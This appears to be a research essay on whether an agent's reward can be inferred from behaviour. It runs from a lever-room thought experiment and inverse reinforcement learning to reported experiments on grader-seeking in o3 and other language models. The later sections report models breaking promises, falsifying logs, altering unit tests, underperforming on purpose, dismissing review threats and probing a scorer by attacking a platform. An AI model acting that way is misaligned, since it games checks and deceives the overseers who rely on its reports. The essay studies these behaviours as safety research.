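In the lever room, the original agent gives "red" and "blue" probability 0.5 each, and the paying lever pays 1. A second agent gives "red" probability 0.8 and "blue" 0.2. Its payoffs are the original ones multiplied by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 in red rooms and by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 in blue rooms. The paying lever is now worth those amounts, and grey is worth 0.375 in a red room and 1.5 in a blue one.

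| Policy | Beliefs 0.5 and 0.5 | Beliefs 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red first, then stay or switch | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 9 = 9.5 | 0.8 × 6.25 + 0.2 × 22.5 = 9.5 |
| Grey ten times | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 6 = 6 | 0.8 × 3.75 + 0.2 × 15 = 6 |
| Red ten times | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 | 0.8 × 6.25 + 0.2 × 0 = 5 |

The display has to keep showing 1, 0 and 0.6. If it showed the new payoffs, a single grey pull would reveal θ, because it would show 0.375 in one kind of room and 1.5 in the other. So the proof depends on treating the reward signal as separate from the reward function.

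More evidence about θ doesn't help an observer tell the agents apart. Suppose both agents see an inspection read "red", and inspections are right with probability 0.8. The agent that started at 0.5 moves to 0.8, and the agent that started at 0.8 moves to 0.94. For the first agent, the levers are now worth 0.8 (red), 0.2 (blue) and 0.6 (grey). For the second, they are worth about 0.59, 0.15 and 0.44. These are the first agent's values multiplied by 0.735, so both agents pull red.

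The agents choose differently if someone draws θ again. Suppose the display is blank and both agents watch someone reset the room by tossing a fair coin. Both now give "red" probability 0.5, but their payoffs still differ. The even-odds agent values the levers at 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 and pulls grey. The other agent values them at about 0.31, 1.25 and 0.94 and pulls blue.

Decision theorists know this as the problem of state-dependent utility. *Realism and representations in decision theory* argues that descriptions of an agent can determine the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent, if they attribute very different beliefs to it. In practice, people infer beliefs by assuming something about rewards. For example, a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues, mentioned in Rawat and Rust's survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*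 (2026), estimates how servers think the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning the game. To do this, it assumes that a server gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and it restricts the form the beliefs can take. We can't check such an assumption about a trained network's rewards just by watching it pull levers.

### Working backward from behavior to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behavior. Ng and Russell (2000), who introduced the approach in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. The set is large, a problem they called degeneracy. They suggested picking the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms other policies by the most, but the other reward functions in the set fit the behavior just as well.

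One reward function in the set gives every action the same reward. An agent with this reward function is indifferent between actions and can behave in any way, so no single experiment can show that an agent's reward isn't constant (Amin and Singh, *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2016). A method that always recognized indifferent agents would misjudge some agents that do have a goal, because an indifferent agent might act exactly like them.

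Rawat and Rust give a reward function that fits the choices of any partly random agent. It rewards each action by the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. With three states and three actions, their formula gives 34 unknown numbers for the agent's rewards, beliefs and discount factor, while the policy supplies only 6 numbers to determine them.

These results assume that the agent pursues its reward competently. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns a reward function into a policy. Any reward function then fits any policy, because there is always a planner that produces that policy no matter what reward function it receives. For the stay-or-switch policy, their argument gives three odd but valid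 pairs:

- a reward of zero for everything, with a planner that always outputs stay-or-switch
- a reward of 1 for each pull that stay-or-switch prescribes, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward
- a reward of −1 for each prescribed pull, with a planner that takes the lowest immediate reward

The zero-reward pair describes an agent with no goal. The pair that rewards each prescribed pull gives the agent a fixed but uninformative utility over histories. The pair with negative rewards describes an agent that dislikes everything it does and always fails to avoid it.

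Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such pairs, though they seem contrived, are among the simplest, as measured by the length of the shortest program that describes a pair. Since a pair determines the policy, no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself, and these pairs are only slightly more complex than it. Changing the sign of both the reward function and the planner also adds almost nothing to the program's length, so an observer can't use simplicity even to tell a goal from its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that these results depend on using a reasonable programming language, which nobody has managed to define. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about how the agent plans or what it values, and can't get them from more observation.

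This result also limits what experiments on the lever agent can show. Whatever the agent does in a new room, someone can write a longer rule that prescribes it, with no goal behind it. However, Armstrong and Mindermann consider an observer who already knows the whole policy and has nothing left to predict, whereas someone testing a network knows only part of its policy. If "it wants payoffs" correctly predicts the result of the next experiment, it does better than a rule that has to be extended after every result.

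### Which ambiguities matter in a new room

Two descriptions of an agent's reward can differ in ways that never matter. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines when such an ambiguity is harmless. Let $f(R)$ be the data that a reward function $R$ would produce, and $g(R)$ be what we want to compute from $R$. The ambiguity is harmless if $f(R_1)=f(R_2)$ always implies $g(R_1)=g(R_2)$. An ambiguity can therefore be harmless for predicting the agent in familiar rooms but harmful for predicting it elsewhere. The framework describes the limit of infinite data, so watching the agent for longer in the same room wouldn't resolve the ambiguity.

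| Change to the reward function | When it changes what the agent does |
|---|---|
| Multiply every payoff by the same positive number | never |
| Add the same number to every payoff | when the agent can end the episode early |
| Rescale each θ's payoffs and adjust the prior to compensate | when someone redraws θ or the agent can choose it |
| Add a value for entering a state and subtract it on leaving | when the agent attaches these amounts to its actions and the actions lead somewhere new |
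| Move reward between an action's possible outcomes, keeping its average | when the odds of those outcomes change |
| Count readings instead of payoffs | when the display and the levers disagree |

Adding a constant to every payoff doesn't change the agent's behavior in a room with exactly ten pulls, but it can if the agent is free to leave. Suppose we subtract 1 from every payoff and let the agent walk out at any time for 0. The paying lever is now worth 0, grey −0.4 and the wrong lever −1, so the agent leaves at once. With the original payoffs, it would have stayed to earn 9.5.

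Potential shaping adds a value when an agent enters a state and takes it back when the agent leaves. Suppose a building has two routes, one through room A to a prize of 10 and one through room B to a prize of 8. If the agent loses 5 on entering A and regains 5 on leaving, the route through A is still worth 10. Now suppose the agent has attached the penalty to going through A's door, and in a new building that door leads directly to the prize of 10, with no room A. The agent would lose 5 and never regain it, so it values that route at 5 and goes to B. If the penalty were attached to being in room A, it wouldn't apply here, and the agent would still choose the 10. Rawat and Rust make the general point that reward functions can agree in one environment and lead to different behavior once actions have different effects.

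Reward functions that fit the same behavior can differ even more when rewards depend on an action's outcome. Suppose a pull turns on a green or an amber light with equal probability. Rewards of 1 for either light have the same average as 11 for green and −9 for amber. In a new room where green has probability 0.9, the averages are 1 and 9. Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards can depend on outcomes in this way, then wherever the odds change, an action's average reward could take any value and still be consistent with the training data. This particular ambiguity disappears if rewards depend only on the state and the action. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) compromise by using a kind of average of the reward functions that fit.

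Behavior does reveal reward under some conditions. An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more than a perfect one. In the blank room, a perfect agent that always pulls grey shows only that it values grey most. An agent that chooses each lever with probability proportional to $e^{v}$, where $v$ is the lever's value, pulls grey about 1.1 times as often as red, and the logarithm of that ratio is the difference in value, 0.1. For agents that are random in roughly this way, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that one can recover the reward function up to a constant by observing the agent under two discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. This requires the agent to keep the same reward function throughout, and a network in an unfamiliar room may not.

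### Five tests

We can tell the descriptions of the lever agent apart only in rooms where they predict different pulls. Suppose for now that the agent fully understands each new set-up.

Another test is to stop recording readings once θ is known. The display works through the agent's first red or blue pull, then stays dark, and the agent knows this in advance. An agent that wants payoffs pulls red first as usual and earns 9.5. An agent that wants readings would get an expected 0.5 from that pull and nothing afterwards, so it pulls grey ten times for a total of 6 and never learns θ.

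*Offer the display override.* This is the black lever, which raises the readings but not the payoffs.

*The agent gets a reliable note that the paying lever has changed.* The agent has found that red pays and has pulled it five times. According to the note, blue will pay for the remaining five pulls. An agent that wants payoffs switches to blue, and so does an agent that wants readings. The marked-lever agent stays with red, because the first reading marked red permanently.

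Suppose an agent in the blank room, where payoffs are hidden, can give up one pull for an inspection that reveals θ. An agent that wants payoffs will choose the inspection.

*The agent can choose which θ holds.* After the first pull, the agent can flip a free switch that makes the other colored lever the one that gives reward and raises that reward to 2.

| Test | Maximizes readings | Serves the reward function that holds | Maximizes the marked-lever score | Follows stay-or-switch | Wants to leave the building |
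|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording stops once θ is known | grey ten times | red, then the paying lever | red, then the paying lever | red, then the paying lever | grey ten times |
| Display override | uses it | leaves it alone | leaves it alone | leaves it alone | uses it |
| Note that the paying lever has changed | switches at once | switches at once | stays | stays | switches at once |
| Payoffs hidden, θ costs one pull | has no reason to prefer any lever | buys the inspection | grey ten times | red once, then blue | has no reason to prefer any lever |
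| Choice of θ | takes the higher payoff | depends on which function it serves | has no reason to flip the switch | ignores the switch | takes the higher payoff |

The phrase "whichever reward function holds" is ambiguous when the agent can choose θ. If the agent serves the function in force at each pull, it flips the switch, because nine pulls at 2 are worth more than nine at 1. If it serves the function that held when it entered, it gains nothing by flipping the switch. The child who asks the mother in order to end up with the banker's reward function is like the agent that flips the switch. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, such an agent can rig which reward function it learns. In ordinary rooms θ never changes, so training can't determine which of these functions the agent serves.

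In all five tests, an agent that wants to leave the building makes the same choices as one that wants readings, because the attendant looks at readings to decide who may leave. If the attendant counted payoffs instead, the agent that wants to leave would act like one that serves the reward function. To tell an instrumental interest in the score from a terminal one, an experimenter has to break the link between the score and whatever else the agent might want. The attendant could announce that everyone may leave regardless of their total. An agent that wants only to leave would then have no reason to prefer one lever over another. This is harder with a real network, because the experimenter has to guess what the other goal might be.

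### What a result is evidence about

None of these five set-ups occurs in training, so we can't predict how the network will respond to them just from knowing that it is Bayes-optimal in training. Two policies have the same $J$ if they agree on every history that can occur in training. Even if each test had only two possible responses, each of the 2⁵ = 32 combinations would belong to some policy that is optimal in training.

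So if a network uses the override, we learn something about how that network generalizes. We can't conclude that maximizing $J$ leads to using the override, because another network with the same training return might not use it.

Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, compared two networks that differed in little except how they learned to represent their history. One, a version of RL², learned from reward alone, while the other also had to predict its next observation and reward. In one task, an agent chooses between two doors, one hiding a treasure with a reward of 10 and the other a tiger with a penalty of 100. It can first listen for the tiger, which may move, at a penalty of 1. The networks trained in a version where listening was right 70 percent of the time, then faced one where it was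 right 80 percent of the time. The predicting network scored about −16 in the new version, close to the optimum, and RL² scored about −26. RL² had already done worse in the 70 percent version, so the two policies weren't equally good before the change. But the result shows that the same tasks and rewards can produce networks that respond differently to a small change.

Adding the tests to training wouldn't solve the problem, because the network's response would then reflect what training rewarded. The network would learn to leave the override alone if training rewarded payoffs, and to use it if training rewarded readings. Finding out how it generalizes would still take a new test.

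### How the tests can mislead

Some of these tests give the agent a note, which small bandit networks have no input for. A language model can read the note but may misunderstand it. The predictions in the table assume that the agent understands its situation, so a surprising response can come from a misunderstanding rather than an unexpected goal.

A network that keeps pulling the paying lever when recording stops may have payoffs as its goal, or it may not have detected the change and be doing what it did in every training episode. Ten grey pulls aren't conclusive either, because grey is the safe lever and, as Grau-Moya and colleagues showed, some training makes networks cautious about anything new. To check for this, the experimenter could announce an equally unfamiliar but irrelevant change, such as the lights dimming after the first colored pull. A network that also responds to this with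 ten grey pulls is probably reacting to novelty.

Leaving the override alone is weak evidence about the network's goal unless using it would raise the total of the readings. Using the override is clear evidence only if the network had learned what the override does. Otherwise, even an agent whose goal is payoffs can have good reason to try an unfamiliar lever once, in case it gives a higher payoff than the others.

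The rule "repeat after a 1, change color after a 0" makes the same pulls as stay-or-switch in ordinary rooms. After the paying lever changes, an agent following this rule moves to blue only once red has shown a 0, while an agent that uses the note moves before that. Even an immediate switch could be obedience, if the network learned elsewhere to do whatever notes suggest. A note telling it to pull a lever it knows is worthless would help distinguish obedience from interest in payoffs. An agent that wants payoffs can reasonably ignore a note it thinks is probably false.

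A network might inspect out of habit. The experimenter can check by changing the number of pulls, because giving up reward to inspect raises the expected total only when there are at least three pulls. An agent that weighs this tradeoff should inspect with three pulls but not with two.

An agent that fails to use information may still want what the information could bring. Kuo and colleagues trained networks on a bandit with eleven arms. One of the first ten pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh pays at most 1, but its payout identifies the best arm. For example, a payout of 0.3 means that arm 3 pays 5. The network that had to make predictions learned to pull the eleventh arm and then use the information. RL² also learned to pull the eleventh arm early but didn't use the information consistently, even though it had trained on this task and would have earned more by doing so. It probably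 had a poor representation of the task rather than a different goal.

The choice of θ is the hardest result to interpret. Flipping the switch can be sensible if the designers want high payoffs and don't mind where they come from. The choice can also reflect how the agent compares payoffs across rooms. If the display shows equal payoffs for red and blue but the agent always sets θ to "blue", it may resemble the agent for which the paying lever is worth 2.5 in blue rooms and 0.625 in red ones.

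### Looking inside the network

An experimenter can also read a network's posterior from its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, then alter the posterior and watch what the network does. Experimenters usually read it with a probe, a small model trained to predict some quantity from the activations. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) notes that a probe can reveal information without showing that the network uses it. The random networks of Mikulik and colleagues illustrated this, and Kuo and colleagues could likewise map the memory of untrained networks to the correct beliefs.

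Altering an agent's activations gives better evidence. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used probes to find directions in an agent's activations that corresponded to concepts about positions in its environment. Adding these directions to the activations made the agent represent a position differently, for example as one it would never move to, and changed its behavior over whole episodes.

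In the lever room, this method gives exact predictions. Suppose a network has trained with noisy readings, so that its posterior takes many values, and a probe measures the probability $b$ it assigns to "red". With one pull left, red is worth $b$, blue is worth $1-b$ and grey is worth 0.6. If the experimenter gradually raises $b$, a network that acts on its posterior should pull blue while $b$ is below 0.4, grey while it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and red once it is above 0.6.

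The edit might push the network toward a lever without changing anything like a belief. The experimenter can test for this by repeating the edit with more pulls left. When $b$ is 0.5, the network should pull grey if it has one pull left but explore with red or blue if it has ten. If setting $b$ to 0.5 produces a grey pull in both cases, the experimenter has probably found a direction that makes the network pull grey, not one that represents a belief.

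An accurate probe can also give the wrong direction to edit. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) tests probes on a network that predicts a sequence generated by a process with three hidden states, where the correct beliefs are known. It moves the activations toward 496 target beliefs and compares the network's predictions with those that each belief implies. Without regularization, which limits how freely a probe can fit the data, probes tend to rely on features that don't have the right effects when edited. If editing such a feature didn't change the lever network's pulls, one might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use a posterior.

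Editing a network's activations can put it into a state it never reaches by itself. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) contrasts moving activations in a straight line between two states with moving them along the curved surface where the network's ordinary activations lie. Odd behavior after a straight-line edit might show only that the network was in an unnatural state, so an experimenter should try both kinds of edit.

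Even a perfect edit wouldn't show which prior the agent has. For the agent that started at 0.8, the thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 become about 0.73 and 0.86. But its odds on "red" are always four times those of the even-odds agent, so a probe could decode either set of beliefs equally well from the same activations, and the experimenter chooses which set when training the probe.

Evidence from inside the network may do more to show whether it pursues the display's reading or the lever's payoff. The experimenter could train one probe to predict the reading and another to predict the payoff. The two are equal in ordinary rooms, so the probes need examples from rooms where the display is wrong. Using these rooms to train the probes, rather than the network, has the advantage of leaving the network's weights unchanged. If the probes find different directions, the experimenter can change the expected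 reading while holding the expected payoff fixed, then do the reverse, and see which edit changes the lever pulls. If the network has only one representation for both, there may not yet be anything inside it that determines which one it pursues.

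## What experiments on language models show

An agent in the lever room learns what its room rewards by pulling a lever, but a language model can often infer what is rewarded from the task itself. Suppose it gets a programming problem with a file of unit tests, which are short programs that check whether code works. If the model trained on thousands of such problems, it has good reason to expect that passing the tests earns reward. The grader's scoring rule corresponds to θ, and the test file is evidence about it.

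The comparison is only an analogy, because nobody has shown that large language models are Bayes-optimal over their training tasks. Ortega and colleagues' argument applies to a network that has reached the optimum for a fixed distribution of tasks. A language model first learns to predict text, then trains for a limited time on a changing mixture of tasks and graders. Mikulik and colleagues could compare their networks with a known optimal policy for bandits, but no such policy is known for a language model's tasks. The formal results therefore can't predict what a language model will do, but they suggest an experiment. If a model pursues what it believes the grader rewards, changing that belief should change its behavior.

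Ordinary training rarely shows this, because graders mostly reward what developers and users want. An experimenter therefore has to make the model believe that the grader rewards something other than what the user wants.

### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

The simplest way to change a model's belief about what the grader prefers is to state the preference in the prompt, but the model may not believe it or may suspect a test. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) instead changed the belief by fine-tuning models (training them further, which adjusts their weights) on invented articles, memos and style guides written as though certain claims about graders were true.

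They made two copies of each model. One copy read that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer longer loops that do the same job. The other copy read the reverse. Both copies then did programming tasks whose prompts mentioned neither preference. If $R$ is the rate at which a copy uses feature $f$, $G$ is the grader and $D$ is the other party, the grader gap is

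$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

The subscripts show which feature each party prefers, and $\neg f$ is the alternative to $f$. If the first copy writes comprehensions 70 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model that follows users instead of the grader has a negative gap, and one that ignores both has a gap of zero.

The documents describe an opposing party because describing only one party's preference caused a problem in early trials. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European Union law favored comprehensions, inferred that the leadership would support EU law, and wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model that reads only about the grader might conclude that users share the grader's taste. It can't easily conclude this if the documents also say that users want the opposite.

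Højmark and colleagues used two more pairs of features: single or double quotation marks, and code that catches errors or stops on them. They chose these pairs because neither option is the correct one. Besides the preferences of the grader and users, the documents described preferences attributed to OpenAI's leadership and to a fictional EU law, which served as a control. There were about 4,600 documents for each preference of each party. The documents described what the parties rewarded but not how AI models responded, so a model had no behavior to copy.

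A rate that is already near 0 or 100 percent can't move much further, so most of the results are in log-odds, $\ln(R/(1-R))$. An increase of 1 on this scale takes a rate from 50 to 73 percent, or from 90 to 96 percent.

### Models with known targets

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version's gaps favored the party it was trained to please. For the grader-pleasing version, the gap on comprehensions was 81 points when users were the opposing party.

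The results for the user-pleasing version were less convincing. On the three other coding evaluations, it leaned slightly toward the grader when the grader and users disagreed. But the original gpt-oss-120b leaned further that way, so the method detected that training had moved the model toward users. This suggests that changes between related models are more reliable than the size of any single gap. If the documents about graders are more persuasive than those about users, every model's gap will be too large, but the difference between two models may still be informative.

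The check also showed that it can be hard to change a model's belief without involving its preferences. After training on conflicting documents about EU law and OpenAI's leadership, the leadership-pleasing version correctly said what EU law favored only 27 percent of the time. After training on the EU documents alone, it was right every time, so the documents could teach it the fact. In some of its wrong answers, it recalled both preferences and then gave the leadership's.

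All three versions learned from fairly few examples and may have picked up only superficial patterns. Success on these models is therefore weaker evidence that the method can identify a disposition that developed over long training.

### The grader gap during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, of o3, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They came from reinforcement learning meant to improve capabilities, before any safety training. Each checkpoint required 36 fine-tuned copies, one for each combination of three features, six pairs of parties and two directions.

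The copies then went through 14 coding evaluations. Four came from the check on known targets. The other ten put a programming task inside a moral conflict, such as whether to falsify a compliance report or disable a monitoring system. Only the style of the code counted toward the grader gap, not the moral choice.

Averaged over the 14 evaluations, the gap grew from the early to the late checkpoint against all three opposing parties, with an estimated probability of 1.000 for each. The comparisons without a grader changed much less. Their probabilities of growth were 0.62 for users against the leadership, 0.98 for users against EU law and 0.84 for the leadership against EU law. These are probabilities of an increase of any size, so the 0.98 does not imply a large one. If later checkpoints had simply become more responsive to documents about any party's wishes, the comparisons without a grader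 should have changed about as much as those with one.

The probabilities account for chance variation in the models' answers but not for variation between fine-tuning runs, because each rate came from a single fine-tuned copy. Højmark and colleagues repeated one fine-tuning five times on a smaller model and got final rates between 82 and 86 percent. This suggests that the rate varies little between runs, though any two of these runs shared more than four fifths of their documents, which may have made their rates more similar.

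The increase was also uneven. It was clear on the short Python tasks and an evaluation involving a promise, but mixed on ordinary agentic coding and a set of ethical dilemmas. In the dilemmas, the gap between the grader and users more likely shrank than grew. Of the 30 comparisons with a grader in the ten added evaluations, 20 had a probability of growth above 0.95.

The late checkpoint may only have remembered the documents more often. On the ten added evaluations, among the fifth of answers with the longest reasoning, it mentioned the invented preferences about 11 percent of the time, compared with about 1 percent for the early checkpoint. Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only answers in which the model recalled the preferences correctly. The average gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997. However, this filter kept at most 1.1 percent of the early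 checkpoint's answers on any of the ten evaluations, so better recall could still be part of the explanation.

Alternatively, code style may be closer in meaning to "grader" than to "user", and training on code may have strengthened the association. A good test would pit the grader against Python's official style guide, but Højmark and colleagues haven't run that experiment. All of the evidence about change over training comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short tasks.

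### When honesty depends on the grader

Coding style is harmless, so testing it shows little about what a model would give up to satisfy a grader. A second experiment replaced style with a choice between honesty and finishing the task. One copy of each checkpoint read that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy read that the grader rewards honesty, while the leadership demands finishing the task.

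In the evaluation, the model needs a restricted tool to finish its coding task. To get access, it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool. It can then keep the promise and fail the task, or break the promise and finish. Højmark and colleagues ran each copy about 300 times.

| o3 checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards completion | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Difference | Ratio of the odds |
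|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | about 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | about 68 |

A model that followed the leadership would have shown the reverse pattern, breaking more promises when the grader rewarded honesty.

Before fine-tuning, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at a rate close to 87 percent. Documents saying that the grader rewards completion left this rate almost unchanged, while documents saying that it rewards honesty reduced it to 9 percent. This is what we would expect if the model already assumed that completion earns reward, as it usually does in coding tasks. Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate well below its starting point. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made both copies more honest, whatever they learned about the grader.

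In one transcript, the late checkpoint's reasoning included the fact that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure, followed by the claim that graders usually check whether the tests pass. The checkpoint then made the promise and broke it. Højmark and colleagues say they picked this transcript as an illustration, so it isn't evidence of how often the model reasons this way. The difference between 87 and 9 percent doesn't depend on reading the model's reasoning.

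The documents described situations much like the one in the evaluation, so the model didn't have to apply its new belief to a very different case. In a second evaluation, the same copies had to report readings that would bring penalties unless falsified. The difference between the two beliefs was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

These results are good evidence that the late checkpoint's honesty depended on its beliefs about the grader. But that checkpoint had no safety training, so the results don't show that the released o3 was equally sensitive to such beliefs.

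### Models that learned to cheat

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, supplied two models it had trained on coding tasks scored by unit tests. Both had learned to alter the tests instead of solving the problems, a form of reward hacking. If a model learned this only as a narrow trick, it would not be expected to give more weight to a grader's taste in coding style.

The grader gap grew in both models. On short Python tasks, the average gap for comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with public weights. Redwood already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had started seeking reward sooner and more openly. The documents in the experiment never mentioned altering tests, so the models' response to them went beyond the trick they had learned.

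Kimi K2.5's results are harder to interpret because the documents were about OpenAI's graders and leadership, which had no particular relevance to it. Its gaps were also small or negative on the evaluation with the promise, where it rarely used one of the coding styles. The gpt-oss-120b result is much stronger, but it comes from training with a grader that accepted cheating, and a grader that catches cheating might have a different effect.

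### An odd number or an even one

A prompt can also create a conflict between a user and a grader without any fine-tuning. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asks for a random odd number, but stray metadata in the prompt describes a grader that rewards even numbers. A late o3 checkpoint worked out that an even number would score and answered 4. Of the tests for the lever agent, this most resembles the one where a note identifies the lever that will be rewarded, but with a user who asks for the other lever.

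Researchers varied the wording of this task and the name of the field that held the hint. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the early checkpoint or the released o3. It could still do so when the hint was written in Brainfuck, an almost unreadable programming language. It sometimes followed the hint even after a warning that doing so would be misaligned, or that people would review its reasoning if it did. In some of these cases, it did so after concluding that the threat of review was a bluff.

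Even in this simple task, the model's choice of an even number shows that the hint influenced it, but not why. The model might treat the metadata as a more authoritative instruction, or it might treat finding the hint as the real puzzle.

Broader experiments with prompts gave conflicting results about which o3 checkpoint was more reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's and another party's preferences in the prompt and measured the gap as before. Both checkpoints moved toward the grader in every version. The early checkpoint had the larger gaps when the preferences were in the system or developer message, which the people deploying a model normally write. When the preferences were in the user's message, the gap against users rose from 56 to 69 points over training, while the gap against the leadership went from 50 to 48. Results from five other kinds of prompt test also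 conflicted.

A short addition to the user's message, suggesting that the task contained a subtle bug, reversed the result for gpt-5.5, a later OpenAI model that had undergone safety training. The model's gaps in favor of the grader fell from 19 and 40 points to −9 and −5.

Højmark and colleagues think the prompt tests fail because models notice the staged conflict and start reasoning about what the tester wants. They also found that the late checkpoint was worse at following instructions in general, which would shrink its gaps. Both explanations are plausible, but they rely partly on the expectation that reward-seeking grows with training. Only the fine-tuning method matched that expectation, so its disagreement with the prompt method isn't itself evidence for the fine-tuning results.

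### Reasoning about graders before and after safety training

In a study published in March 2026, OpenAI examined o3's written reasoning rather than how its behavior responded to new beliefs. OpenAI counted instances of "metagaming", which it defined as reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the situation described in the prompt. Examples include guessing at hidden tests and wondering whether a monitor will notice a forbidden action.

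This kind of reasoning became more common during o3's capabilities training, in evaluations of both alignment and capabilities. The share of samples in which the model specifically said that a task looked like a test of alignment rose from 2 to 20.6 percent in the alignment evaluations, although training included no such evaluations. It stayed at zero in the capabilities evaluations.

In the log-falsification evaluation, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. Incentives seem to matter more. In another evaluation, the model learns that it won't be deployed if it scores above a certain threshold. Reasoning about being evaluated increased over training in this version, but not when a low score blocked deployment.

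The released o3 had also undergone safety training. Compared with the late checkpoint, it changed in different ways in different evaluations.

| Evaluation | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs to avoid a penalty | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Underperforming to avoid a bad consequence | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
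| Reporting on an impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | not given | not given |

The first row has two possible explanations. Safety training may have removed both the reasoning and the misconduct that came from it, or the model may have learned not to write such thoughts down. OpenAI could not yet tell which was correct. In the second row, both the reasoning and the misconduct increased, so safety training evidently didn't have a uniform effect on how the model thought about graders.

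A model can reason about a grader without doing what it thinks the grader wants. In an evaluation where the model could hide power-seeking answers from a safety board, it reasoned more about reward and oversight as training went on, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began. The frequency of metagaming is therefore a poor measure of whether beliefs about reward change what a model does. Metagaming was also rare in real use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01 percent of a sample of internal coding conversations and 0.03 percent of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic.

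Some evidence from newer models comes from their activations. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in the activations of Claude Opus 4.8 in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found internal differences between tasks that were easier and harder to exploit for reward. When Anthropic altered the activations to weaken the model's representation of the grader, the model's behavior changed and its training reward fell, which suggests that the representation was helping it earn reward.

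### Habits or flexible pursuit

Many people who use these models for ordinary work see little of this behavior. When they ask for advice on designing a program, for example, they get a useful answer, and the model never looks for a hidden answer key. A model that sought a grader's approval in every conversation would waste a lot of effort on graders that don't exist and be much less useful than current models.

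Critics of the simple reward-seeking picture distinguish flexible pursuit of reward, which adapts when the evidence changes, from habits left over from earlier reward. Their example of a habit is the stock phrases of Claude Fable 5, which may have earned reward from an automated judge in training. When a user explains that the phrases are annoying, the model will agree, give a good explanation of why, and keep using them. If it were using them to please this user, it should stop. On this view, models pursue reward flexibly in tasks that look as though someone will score them, and the reward-trained behavior that carries over to ordinary use is mostly habit.

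Defenders of the research reply that models do adapt to what they believe a grader wants, and that the experiments with contrasting beliefs were designed to test whether they do. The critics accept that this happens in some settings, but the two sides still disagree about how common it is outside tasks that look like training or evaluation.

Ordinary use doesn't settle this either. Some programmers report that models regularly cheat on real coding work, especially in long runs without supervision. Training tasks are also often long and unsupervised, so the length of the run may affect cheating more than any sign of a grader does. Good behavior in conversation could come from graders that score answers against detailed criteria, which are hard to satisfy without being helpful.

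A Bayes-adaptive agent would also behave differently in the two settings if a benchmark and a chat gave it different posteriors over graders, so the difference isn't evidence against flexible pursuit. The agent might look for loopholes in the benchmark and give honest advice in the chat because it expected each behavior to earn the most reward in its setting. A better test would keep the task the same and change only the belief about the grader, as the fine-tuning experiments try to do.

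| Evidence | What a fixed habit predicts | What happened | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding style, late o3 checkpoint | same style under both beliefs | style shifted toward the grader's preference | flexible pursuit |
| Promises, early o3 checkpoint | same rate under both beliefs | 40% and 24% | unclear, with weak sensitivity |
| Promises, late o3 checkpoint | same rate under both beliefs | 87% and 9% | flexible pursuit |
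| gpt-oss-120b after learning to cheat | cheating, but no new response to style preferences | average gap rose from 33 to 86 points | flexible pursuit |
| Odd or even number | failure when the hint takes an unfamiliar form | late checkpoint followed hints in several forms | flexible pursuit, or obedience to the hint |
| Reasoning about graders | no clear prediction | more common after capabilities training | neither, without a link to action |
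| Fable 5's stock phrases | they continue when unwelcome | they continued | habit |

Outside these experiments, Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and that their most common stated reason was to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

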